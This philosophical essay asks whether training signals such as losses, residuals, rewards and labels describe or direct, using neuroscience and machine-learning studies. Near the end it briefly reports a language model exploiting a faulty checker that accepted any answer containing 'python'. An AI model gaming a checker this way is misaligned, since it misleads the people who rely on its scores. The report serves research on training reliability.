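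When a bird snaps at a speck that turns out not to be food, it can detect that its prediction failed and change what it responds to. Buckner argues that the bird's internal state represents whatever this kind of learning tends to make it track better over time. If the bird's corrections tend to make the state a better guide to flies, then the state was already about flies when the bird snapped at a bit of soot, and that snap was a mistake.

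Buckner's proposal is for whole animals with fairly flexible learning, so applying it to a single expectation about a lever goes beyond the proposal. But it would give the sensible result that the expectation of 0.4 represents the average reward for a press, because the errors move the expectation toward that average.

Buckner's view is compatible with Shea's. For Buckner, the expectation gets its content from being corrected by errors, and for Shea, the error signal is about that content. This isn't circular, because Buckner only needs errors to *change* the expectation in a certain way, which they could do even if they had no content themselves. Once this process has given the expectation a content, the error signal can be about it. Buckner's view is therefore also compatible with Figdor's, and even with the view that error signals are not representations.

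### Does dopamine really signal an error?

All of this assumes that dopamine signals prediction errors. Dudhabhate and Costa call the resemblance between the two one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but they also list results that the standard model can't explain. Dopamine neurons that project to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many don't seem to signal errors. In 2013 researchers found that when rats approach a reward they fully expect, their dopamine release ramps up, even though there should be no prediction error. A modest change to the model can account for the ramps, but people still disagree about what they mean.

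The signal may also be many numbers instead of one. In one experiment, mice ran along a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and had to turn toward the side with more. As they ran, some dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to the direction it was facing, and others to towers on one side. When the reward came, most of these neurons responded in much the same way.

The feature-specific model of prediction errors explains this by supposing that the brain adds up its expectation from several features of the situation, and that different neurons receive different features. Suppose that the expectation of 0.4 consists of 0.3 from one feature and 0.1 from another. When a reward of 1 arrives, each of two groups of neurons gets half of it and subtracts its own share of the expectation:

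0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

The total is 0.6, as before. Neurons that responded to towers on one side responded more strongly when that side was already ahead, which is when another tower there made a reward more likely. This supports the model, because a purely visual response would not depend on which side was ahead.

Later work adds some support for the idea. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found that certain dopamine neurons have visual responses that fit the model, though these responses could also come from a different visual pathway. The simulations in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* show that dopamine's diffuse connections could in principle carry an error with several components. Some dopamine neurons also respond when a reward has the expected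 value but unexpected features. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* proposes that the pattern of activity across a group of neurons shows what was different about the reward.

This mainly changes what carries the content in Shea's argument. If the brain combines the components before updating anything, the combined signal, not any single neuron, describes the 0.6. If the components stay separate, there may be several smaller descriptions and directives, each about part of an expectation.

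In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) propose that dopamine can set the learning rate while something else carries the error. In the lever example, extra dopamine would then change the learning rate of 0.1 but not the error of 0.6. Doubling the rate would raise the expectation to 0.52 after a pleasant surprise, but it would also make the expectation fall twice as far after a disappointment.

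To tell these possibilities apart, Coddington and colleagues trained thirsty mice to expect sweetened water shortly after a tone. The mice gradually learned to start licking before the water came, which let them collect it sooner. The performance error is how quickly a mouse collected the water compared with how quickly it could have been expected to. A mouse that is already licking is close to its best speed, so chance variation mostly makes it slower, and its errors tend to be negative. A mouse that isn't licking has more room to be faster than expected by chance, so its errors tend to be positive.

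The researchers then gave some mice a burst of extra dopamine activity with the water, but only on trials when they were already licking. If dopamine is a positive error or a reward, the extra dopamine should strengthen the habit of licking early. If it sets the learning rate, it should magnify the mostly negative errors and weaken the habit. These mice came to lick less than untreated mice. Another group, which received the extra dopamine only when they had not been licking, came to lick more.

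These bursts roughly doubled the natural response to the water. When the researchers used a much larger and longer burst on trials with licking, the effect reversed and the mice licked more, as if they had received a positive error. Coddington and colleagues note that stimulation this strong is common in the field. If the earlier experiments activated neurons much more strongly than a real reward does, they might show what dopamine can do without showing what it normally does. Schultz, however, thinks that the artificial signals in several such experiments have roughly the same time course as natural ones. The groups in the licking experiment were small, with five mice receiving the brief bursts while licking, six receiving them when not licking, and four receiving the large bursts.

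*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (February 2026) found that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. If the gap doubles, a mouse learns about twice as much from each reward, so over a fixed period it learns the same amount from half as many rewards. This result also counts against the simple rule, because a fixed learning rate of 0.1 per trial can't produce it. The study explains the result with a different model, in which animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it.

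If Coddington and colleagues are right that ordinary dopamine signals set a learning rate, Shea's argument does not apply to those signals, because a learning rate doesn't describe how wrong an expectation was. But the argument is about a signal's role in learning, whichever cells experiments show to play that role, so it would still apply to whatever does carry the signed error in the brain. The licking model needs such an error too.

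### The residual's closest relative

The dopamine error in Shea's argument keeps its sign, as does the residual in a training program. If the expectation is the output and the reward is the label, they differ only in the order of subtraction, so the error of 0.6 becomes a residual of −0.6.

The squared loss for this press would be 0.36. Squaring removes the error's sign, so that number alone wouldn't show whether the brain should raise its expectation, as it should here, or lower it.

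The brain's rule can be written as gradient descent on a squared loss. The gradient for the first press is 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2, and with a step size of 0.05 the expectation goes from 0.4 to 0.46, as before. Adding 100 to the squared loss would again leave the update unchanged, but adding 100 to the dopamine error would raise the expectation to 10.46. Shea's argument depends on a signal whose value is used directly in the update, so it supports a directive reading of the residual or the gradient much better than a directive reading of the loss value.

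Even the residual doesn't exactly match the monkey's error signal. The monkey's error changes the expectation itself, while a training program changes the output indirectly, by changing weights. In the one-weight network, the residual of −4 raised w because the input was 2. If the input had been −2, the same residual would have lowered w. The residual determines which way the output should move, but the program has to combine it with the input to determine how to change the weight.

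The argument applies more easily to programs that use temporal-difference learning, including one that learned to play backgammon at a master level, because their errors enter the update in the same way as the monkey's. In supervised training, the residual can be a metarepresentation only if the network's output already represents something. A predicted house price plausibly does, because it can be right or wrong about what a house will sell for. If the output is only an intermediate value in a calculation, the residual may be only a difference between two quantities.

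## Can a single number represent a goal state?

A loss of 16 does not identify the output that a network was supposed to give. In the one-weight network it came from an output of 2 and a label of 6, but other pairs give the same value:

| output | label | residual | loss value | where the output should go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 | up to 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 16 | down to 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 16 | down to −2 |

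Someone who knows only that the loss was 16 can't tell which row it came from, so they don't know the target or the direction to it.

Subtracting the signed residual from the output gives the label, 2 − (−4) = 6. The output and the squared-error loss of 16 narrow the label down only to 6 or −2. If a network has two outputs and the loss is the sum of their squared errors, the possible labels for a loss of 16 form a circle.

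The target is a little easier to recover from a cross-entropy loss. If a network gives 0.6 to "dog", 0.25 to "cat" and 0.15 to "horse", and the loss is 1.386, the label must have been "cat". But inferring the label requires all three probabilities as well as the loss.

Different loss values can also occur with the same label. Over ten training steps, the loss falls from 16 to 0.0006 while the label stays at 6. If every loss value meant "output the label", these very different numbers would mean the same thing, and the same number would mean different things in the first and third rows of the table. Shea requires this kind of content to rest on a correlation, but the size of a loss doesn't correlate with the output the label specifies.

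A defender of the directive reading could point to the hen's food call, which doesn't specify a place either, because the hen's position supplies it. Similarly, a loss of 16 computed while the label 6 is in memory might mean "bring the output to that label". This is a fair reply to the claim that the target must be recoverable from the number. But chicks do respond to the call, whereas in plain gradient descent the program gets both the target and the direction from the residual, so the label would supply the whole instruction and the 16 would add nothing to it.

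### A system with a stored target

Shea's comparator is a useful contrast, because one of its numbers does represent a goal state. Imagine a toy vehicle on a straight track. One internal level, r, rises and falls with the vehicle's position. Another level, t, stays fixed. The vehicle subtracts one from the other,

δ = t − r

and δ sets the speed and direction of its wheels. Suppose t is 6. From position 2, δ is 4 and the vehicle moves right. From position 10, δ is −4 and it moves left. At 6, δ is zero and it stops. If someone pushes it along the track, it comes back.

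In this system, r describes where the vehicle is, and t directs it to a place. If the vehicle squared δ before passing it to the wheels, the wheels would receive 16 at both position 2 and position 10, so they would have to turn the same way at both.

Shea gives the vehicle a history that makes position 6 a goal rather than just the place where it stops. The vehicle needs to recharge, and there is a power source at 6. t changes at random until the vehicle happens to reach the power source and recharges, which fixes the value of t. Shea thinks that if an earthquake in a workshop had thrown the same vehicle together by chance, nothing would yet make stopping at 6 a success or stopping at 7 a failure.

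In models of how the brain moves an arm, the brain likewise subtracts an estimate of the arm's state from the desired state and uses the error to adjust the motor command. The estimate can be a prediction, so the brain can correct the movement before sensory feedback arrives. The desired state is separate from both the estimate and the error. Shea suggests that a rat might use the same brain cell to describe where it is and to direct where it goes. A cell that fires at a certain location describes the rat as being there, but if the rat's brain activates that cell as a target and the rat moves to reduce the difference between its current location and the target, the cell directs it to go there.

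In training, the label is a target for the output, not for the loss value. To steer the loss value as the vehicle steers its position, the program would need a stored loss level to serve as t. Polyak's step size and flooding use one, but plain gradient descent does not.

Usually nobody could supply the right loss level anyway, because finding the lowest reachable loss is most of the work of training. Suppose the one-weight network's training data has a second example, with input 1 and label 4. No weight fits both examples, since the first needs w = 3 and the second needs w = 4. Gradient descent on the average loss settles at w = 3.2, where the outputs are 6.4 and 3.2. The program finds this weight and its average loss of 0.4 without anyone entering either value beforehand.

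The program in this example can't reach a loss of zero, and adding 100 to the loss function would put zero out of reach in every example without changing the training. So zero doesn't seem to be an implicit target, even though a squared error can't go lower. The weight stops moving at 3.2 because the gradient is zero there, much as a marble stops at the bottom of a bowl without containing a record of where the bottom is.

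### "Less of this"

The argument so far counts against "output 6" as the content of a loss value, but not against "make the loss smaller". People follow instructions of this kind all the time. Someone asked to turn the music down, for example, can do so without knowing what volume the neighbours want.

A magnitude can also have content because of its place among other magnitudes. A mercury level in a thermometer represents 20 degrees only because higher levels go with higher temperatures. Brains seem to use magnitudes like this. Shea describes monkeys that learn to pick the fuller of two buckets, using brain activity that increases with the number of objects in each. A loss of 16 could likewise represent a larger error than a loss of 5.76. Directives can vary in degree too. When two desires conflict, what an animal does depends partly on their strength. So perhaps a loss of 16 is a stronger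 directive to do "less of this" than a loss of 5.76.

Philosophers have debated this kind of content in connection with valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experiences such as pains and tastes. Martínez and Barlassina defend the view that valence is a command in *The informational profile of valence*. On this view, an unpleasant experience has the content "Get less of this!" and a pleasant one has the content "Get more of this!". (Defenders of the view disagree about whether "this" is something in the world, such as an injury, or the experience itself.) The command specifies what to do but not how, so a person who feels cold might put on a coat or light a fire.

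Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence* that valence represents roughly how good or bad something is for the animal, much as we can have an impression of how many birds are in a flock without counting them. On this view, the feeling itself doesn't prescribe an action. A separate process compares the values of the options and forms an intention.

Martínez and Barlassina rely on a version of Zollman's test, by which a command carries more information about behaviour than about the world. They also expect commands to arise later in the chain from sensing to acting. One of their examples is a 1976 experiment by Mower, in which people whose bodies were too warm or too cold rated how pleasant various temperatures felt. Cold felt good to overheated people and bad to chilled ones. A rating alone is therefore almost no guide to the temperature of the stimulus or the body, but it is a good guide to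 what the person will do next.

An opponent can answer that pleasantness represents a fact about the combination, that this outside temperature is good for a body in this state. Martínez and Barlassina reply that this fact is an artificial disjunction: cold outside and a hot body, or heat outside and a cold body. Their reply seems weak. A loss of 16 also corresponds to a long disjunction of output-label pairs, but in every pair the output and label differ by 4. The pleasant combinations plausibly have something in common too, because they all bring the body back towards its normal temperature.

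Carruthers adds an argument from teleosemantics. Valence guides decisions and learning as it does because it has carried information about what helps or harms the animal. On accounts like Shea's, it must then at least describe value, so anyone who thinks it is a command should accept that it is a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes and commands. Carruthers also argues that the command is unnecessary. For example, when a fruit turns out less delicious than expected, we can explain the resulting learning as a correction to a stored value.

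Two of Carruthers's other arguments are empirical. The first is that valence signals occur mainly outside the brain networks that plan movements and maintain goals. Martínez and Barlassina answer that "less of this" is neither a plan nor a goal, since an exhausted marathon runner feels a command to stop but still intends to finish. The second is that many people stare at horrible sights, such as accidents. If the unpleasantness of seeing one meant "less of this experience", they should look away.

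### Which model fits a loss?

By Martínez and Barlassina's informational test, a loss value in plain gradient descent looks like a description. A loss of 16 fully determines the size of the error but not the change in the weight, which may rise or fall by 0.8 with an input of 2 and a step size of 0.05. Their other test gives no answer, because the loss value isn't an intermediate step in computing the new weight from the data. They offer both tests only as fallible evidence, and the earlier motor command example shows that information can be misleading. The main problem with "less of this" is that nothing in plain gradient descent responds to it.

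Programs that train from loss values alone do respond to them, and Carruthers's model seems to fit these programs better. In Martínez and Barlassina's example, a hungry person imagines eating an apple, which feels like +5, and drinking water, which feels like +1, and picks the apple. They say that valence in such models carries perfect information about the choice. But the +5 alone doesn't determine the choice, since the person would have picked the water if it had felt like +10. Similarly, when a program tries two weights and gets a loss of 14.44 at w = 1.1, it raises the weight only because the loss at w = 0.9 was higher. Each number looks like a value on a common scale that something else compares with other values.

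An imperativist can say that commands also compete and that the stronger one wins. Carruthers accepts that decisions can be described either way. But in a training program the competition is a single subtraction, and calling the two numbers commands doesn't help explain it. The normalized score in evolution strategies is still the best case for reading a number as the command "more of this".

A theory of valence by Juechems and Summerfield, which Martínez and Barlassina discuss, resembles a loss quite closely. In this theory, an animal has a set of goals and acts to reduce its distance from them. Its actions feel pleasant when they reduce that distance and unpleasant when they increase it. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, mentions the theory as one answer to where rewards come from, since animals don't receive them from an outside source the way players receive points in a video game. People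 may set themselves goals such as getting married, and reward may be a by-product of computing how far away those goals are.

But this is another comparator. The model keeps goals separate from distances, and a distance, however unpleasant, doesn't specify the goal it is measured from. Even if the unpleasantness is a command to get closer, something else specifies the end state.

### Reducing a number and reaching a state

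Reducing a loss can lead to a goal state, so the instructions "reduce this" and "reach this state" are easy to confuse. But a program can sometimes follow the first when it can't follow the second. With the two training examples above, it can reduce the average loss from 12.5 to 0.4, although no weight gives both labels. With cross-entropy and ordinary labels, there may be no final state to reach, because the network can always lower the loss by becoming more confident. A probability of 0.99 for the right class gives a loss of 0.010, and a probability of 0.999 gives 0.001.

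Naming a goal state also leaves out distinctions that a ranking includes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a small grid in which one square is the goal and another is on fire. If the task is only to reach the goal quickly, an agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves the starting square both fail. Most people would say that the first agent did worse.

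A loss function ranks outputs. With a label of 6, squared error gives 0 to an output of 6, 1 to an output of 5, and 16 to outputs of 2 and 10. Anyone who has the whole function can find the target from its lowest point. So if anything represents a goal state, the function combined with the label is a much better candidate than the loss value.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) similarly argue that a reward of 7 in reinforcement learning has meaning only through the preferences that the rewards are meant to express. Quite different numbers can express the same preferences, just as adding 100 to every loss leaves the outputs in the same order.

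### The reward hypothesis

The most developed research on which goals a single number can express comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a number called a reward after each action. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximizing the expected total of these rewards. Minimizing a loss is the same as maximizing its negative, so a loss is easy to convert into a reward.

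The total usually discounts later rewards, as temporal-difference learning does. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4 add up to

2 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 4 = 4.016

A single reward can be a poor guide to what the agent should do. In Haas's example of making coffee, grinding the beans may bring no reward, but it has a high expected value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

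Abel and colleagues proved that Markov rewards can't express some tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's present situation and action. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind, and Bob maximizes whatever reward she sets. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Suppose Alice wants Bob to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, but doesn't mind which. If Bob's situation is just his position, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

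A smaller example shows why. Bob goes back and forth between rooms A and B and presses a red or a green button in each. Alice wants him to press red in one room and green in the other. Whatever rewards she picks,

(red in A + green in B) + (green in A + red in B) = (red in A + red in B) + (green in A + green in B)

The left side adds up the two acceptable policies and the right side the two unacceptable ones. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Alice could get what she wants with a reward that depended on Bob's last press. She could also use more than one number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several components can always pick out such a set of policies.

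To see how common tasks like Alice's are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 at a time, and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. In nearly every kind of environment they tried, rewards could not express some of the tasks. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that rewards cannot express some tasks that rank policies and some that rank sequences of events.

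Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

1. *Completeness.* Of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent.
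2. *Transitivity.* If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you prefer the apple to the chocolate.
3. *Independence.* If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. *Continuity.* If the banana comes between the other two, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

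The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of your preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that step. If the factor is 1 and the two histories are equally likely, you don't care which of them the extra step delays. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions.

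Some plausible goals don't meet the conditions for being represented by a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose parts can't be compared, as some philosophers believe is true of justice and mercy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the conditions under which a single reward can express three further classes of task, including tasks that balance several objectives and tasks that are sensitive to risk.

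*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that many of an animal's goals set a minimum standard, and that such goals can also be impossible to represent with a single number. Suppose an animal wants as much food as it can get while keeping its average risk of being caught below 10%. Foraging in the open brings 30 units of food at a 15% risk, and foraging under cover brings 10 units at a 5% risk, so it prefers cover. Now suppose it will spend half its days in the burrow either way, with no food and no risk. The open now averages 15 units at a 7.5% risk, and cover averages 5 units at 2.5%, so it prefers the open. Adding the same safe option to both choices has reversed its preference, which violates the independence axiom. Many everyday targets are standards of this kind, so an instruction to maximize a total cannot always replace a goal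 of reaching a target.

All these results concern whole reward functions. They establish whether some assignment of numbers to every possible step would rank the agent's options correctly, and they don't give any single number a separate meaning. In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the preferences fix the rewards only up to a choice of scale, so multiplying every reward by ten, which turns the 7 into 70, wouldn't change the goal. The sign of a reward does matter, since a step with a positive reward is better than no step at all.

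Rewards can even change by different amounts without changing the best behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, rewards herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. If she doesn't penalize slow days, her best plan is to alternate them with fast ones, collecting a reward each time she speeds up. If she does penalize herself for slowing down, by the right amount, the gains and losses cancel out and her best plan is again the one that suits the marathon. The behaviour that one day's reward encourages therefore depends on the rewards and penalties for the other days.

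The loss function ranks 16 as worse than 5.76 and better than 31.36, but a position in a ranking is a result, so it doesn't make 16 represent a goal. A runner who learns that she came sixteenth finds out how she did, but she needed to know before the start that the aim was to come first.

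## What do the labels contribute?

In training, the label works much like the stored level t in Shea's toy vehicle, because the program pushes the output toward the label. So if anything in a training step prescribes a target, the label is a more natural candidate than the loss value.

But labels also describe things. The 6 may be the price a house sold for, and anyone can check the label "cat" by looking at the picture. People correct a label that doesn't fit its picture, whereas the training program changes the network when an output doesn't fit the label. In Anscombe's terms, the label is the detective's list relative to the picture and the shopping list relative to the output.

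Shea finds a similar combination in ALCOVE, a small neural network from 1992 that learns to categorise objects. Shea supposes that it has learned to sort them into two boxes. Its input nodes respond to features such as brightness and size, each middle-layer node responds to one particular object, and the output nodes respond to the object's category. An active output node correlates equally well with the object being type A and with it ending up in box A, and the network sorts correctly by exploiting both correlations. Shea therefore treats the output as a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes the object as type A and directs the system to put it in box A. The middle-layer nodes only describe, because each correlates with an object but not with any particular behaviour.

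The same reasoning applies to labels, although they belong to the training data and ALCOVE's outputs come from a trained network. A label both describes a picture and directs the output for it. Training produces a useful classifier partly because the label "cat" mostly goes with pictures of cats, and partly because the label leads the classifier to output "cat".

Whether a label also prescribes a target depends on what the program does with it. On an example held out for testing, the program compares the network's output with the label and counts the mistakes, but it doesn't change the network, so the label only describes the example.

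The same label can even be used to train a model away from the right answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained a language model on arithmetic problems with a reward of 1 for answers that did not match the label and 0 for answers that did. Although the labels were true, the training quickly eroded the model's mathematical ability. A label doesn't set a target by itself, because the target depends on how training uses the label.

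### When the label is wrong

A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a picture shows a dog, somebody has labelled it "cat", and the network gives 0.7 to "dog", 0.2 to "cat" and 0.1 to "horse". With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the probability minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

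| class | output | gradient with the label "cat" | gradient with the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| cat | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| horse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The program's update moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the wrong label raises the score for "cat" and lowers the score for "dog". Although the label is wrong, the program is making the update it was designed to make. Similarly, a hen's food call serves its purpose when it brings her chicks running, even if there is no food.

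This update fulfils the label's directive even though it probably makes the network worse at recognising dogs, because a directive can concern a means as well as an end. In Shea's example, one state directs an animal to get sugar and another directs the hand movement that gets it. The label directs the network to output "cat" for this one picture, as a means to the end of classifying new pictures correctly. A bad choice of means can defeat that end.

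Wrong labels are common in some standard datasets. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of how programs check answers in training, reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It gives an error rate of about 20% for PRM800K, a collection of judgements on individual steps in mathematical solutions.

The error rate can be much higher. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 examples from BIRD, which pairs questions in ordinary English with database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). They corrected the errors and trained five models on each version. Training on the original version led to 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one. The truth of the labels therefore helps explain how well training works, as the descriptive reading requires.

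### Fitting random labels

A well-known experiment removed the connection between labels and pictures altogether. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. They kept the pictures, the loss function and the training settings the same. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of the networks, where "correct" means matching the label:

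| network | true labels, training pictures | true labels, new pictures | random labels, training pictures | random labels, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| plain network with three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

Guessing would match 10% of the random labels, but the networks learned them almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network matched 95.20% of about a million random labels.

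The loss fell close to zero with both sets of labels, but the resulting networks gave different outputs for the same pictures. So the labels, rather than the loss function or the loss value, determine which output goes with which training picture. The loss function matters more when a network can't match every label, because it then determines which compromise is best, as it did for the line fitted to twenty points with one mistyped label.

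However, the labels don't determine what a network does with new pictures. All three networks matched the true labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new pictures ranged from 52% to 86%, so something about the networks themselves must account for the difference. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* also showed that a network's capacity can't explain why it does well on new pictures, since the same network can memorise nonsense.

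Researchers are still working on that puzzle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that an informative explanation has to include factors such as the geometry of the data and the biases of the training algorithm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines how a perfect fit to the training data can be harmless. A network also learns something from its inputs whatever the labels are. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training on random labels sometimes helped networks that were then trained on new pictures, and sometimes hurt them. It could hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

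The random labels in CIFAR10 seem not to have described the pictures at all, so the nine tenths that didn't match their pictures would not count as false. A beaver's tail slap can be a false alarm because tail slaps have the function of going with danger, but nothing gave the random labels the function of going with the right pictures. The labels still determined what the networks learned to output, and fitting them counted as success because the experiment was meant to test whether networks could do so. A label can therefore direct training without describing its picture. Labels in a test set can describe their pictures even though they play no part in training.

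### Giving the answer and giving a score

In their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto distinguish instructive feedback from evaluative feedback. Instructive feedback gives the correct answer regardless of what the learner did, while evaluative feedback scores what the learner did without showing whether something else would have been better. Butlin likewise notes that feedback in supervised learning specifies the correct output for the input, whereas a reward doesn't.

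Suppose a network has ten classes to choose from and answers "dog" for a picture of a cat. The feedback "cat" settles the matter, but the feedback "wrong" leaves nine possibilities. (With only two classes, "wrong" would be just as useful.)

A loss value on its own is evaluative because it only scores an output, while the label is instructive because it specifies the correct output. Plain gradient descent uses the label through the residual, whereas evolution strategies use only loss values.

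Many language models now learn mathematics through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which combines a label with evaluative feedback. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then normalizes the rewards within the group, as evolution strategies do with their scores. If one answer in four matches, it gets 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes the matching answer more likely and the others less likely.

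If none of the four answers matches the label, all the adjusted scores are zero and the problem has no effect on the model. Supervised training on the same label would have moved the model toward the correct answer, but here the label can only select among answers the model already produces.

### Rewards for wrong answers and coin flips

This limit helps to explain some surprising results from 2025. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It got 49.4% right before training. They then tried several rewards, including some that had little to do with correctness:

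| what earned a reward | gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| matching the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The incorrect labels were the model's most common answers on problems where those answers were wrong. The coin flip used no label.

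Other model families responded much less. Shao and colleagues attribute this partly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing computer code while working on a problem, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 35.0% of the answers without code. After training with the spurious rewards, it used code in about 90% or more of its answers. To test whether code helped, they made each model begin its answer by saying it would use the programming language Python.

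| model | answers with code before training | correct before training | correct when told to start with Python | effect of training on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% | large gain |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 41.6% | 22.2% | clear gain |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% | little or no gain |
| OLMo2-7B | 0% | 9.0% | 7.8% | little or no gain |

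Using code made Qwen2.5-7B perform worse, and training on incorrect answers made that model use code less. The same kind of reward therefore pushed two related models in opposite directions, each toward what it already did well. But code can't be the whole explanation, because training on incorrect answers still helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B as much on MATH-500 when answers containing code got no reward.

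The benefit of coin-flip rewards is harder to explain, since good and bad answers are equally likely to be rewarded. The paper's February 2026 revision attributes the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change the probability of each word. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. In their runs without clipping, performance improved or got worse by chance.

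Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards, although it makes a model's outputs less varied. They also report gains in Llama and in QwQ, another family of models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle.

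Another possibility is that the spurious rewards only made it easier for Qwen to recall answers it had memorised. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any of the problems in a benchmark released later. To test the memorisation explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on them. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones.

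Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. After they removed these, training on the remaining incorrect answers gave a score 9 percentage points below training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding format alone. When they used random whole numbers as labels, the model performed worse than it had before training.

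Memorisation and false "errors" probably account for much of the original result, but not for Chen and colleagues' gains in other model families. In any case, a higher score on MATH-500 doesn't show that the labels gave the model any answers. A label chosen by coin flip can't direct a model toward the right answer, so if training on it helps, the direction has to come from the model and the training method.

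Accurate labels still matter, though a model can learn well even when many are wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), models trained with up to 30% wrong labels mostly did about as well as those trained with clean ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% of labels wrong. But when 90% were wrong, training on about 120 correct labels mixed with 1,100 wrong ones worked less well than training on a single correctly labeled example.

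The pattern of the errors can matter more than their number, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent error in a way that it can't exploit random ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checking program wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly.

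### Where the label comes from

The labels discussed so far are answers that somebody could check against a picture or a problem, but many labels have no human labeller. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues that language modelling, image generation and game-playing all reduce to learning from labelled pairs, once researchers find a way to recast them.

A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, and the label is the word that actually comes next. If a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the label after "is" is "Sydney", which correctly describes the web page even though the sentence is false. The writer wasn't labelling anything. The word gets its function as a label from the program that pairs each stretch of text with what follows it, much as a chameleon's new colour gets its function from the mechanism that produces it. The label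 therefore describes the text, and it can be false only if something goes wrong in copying or pairing.

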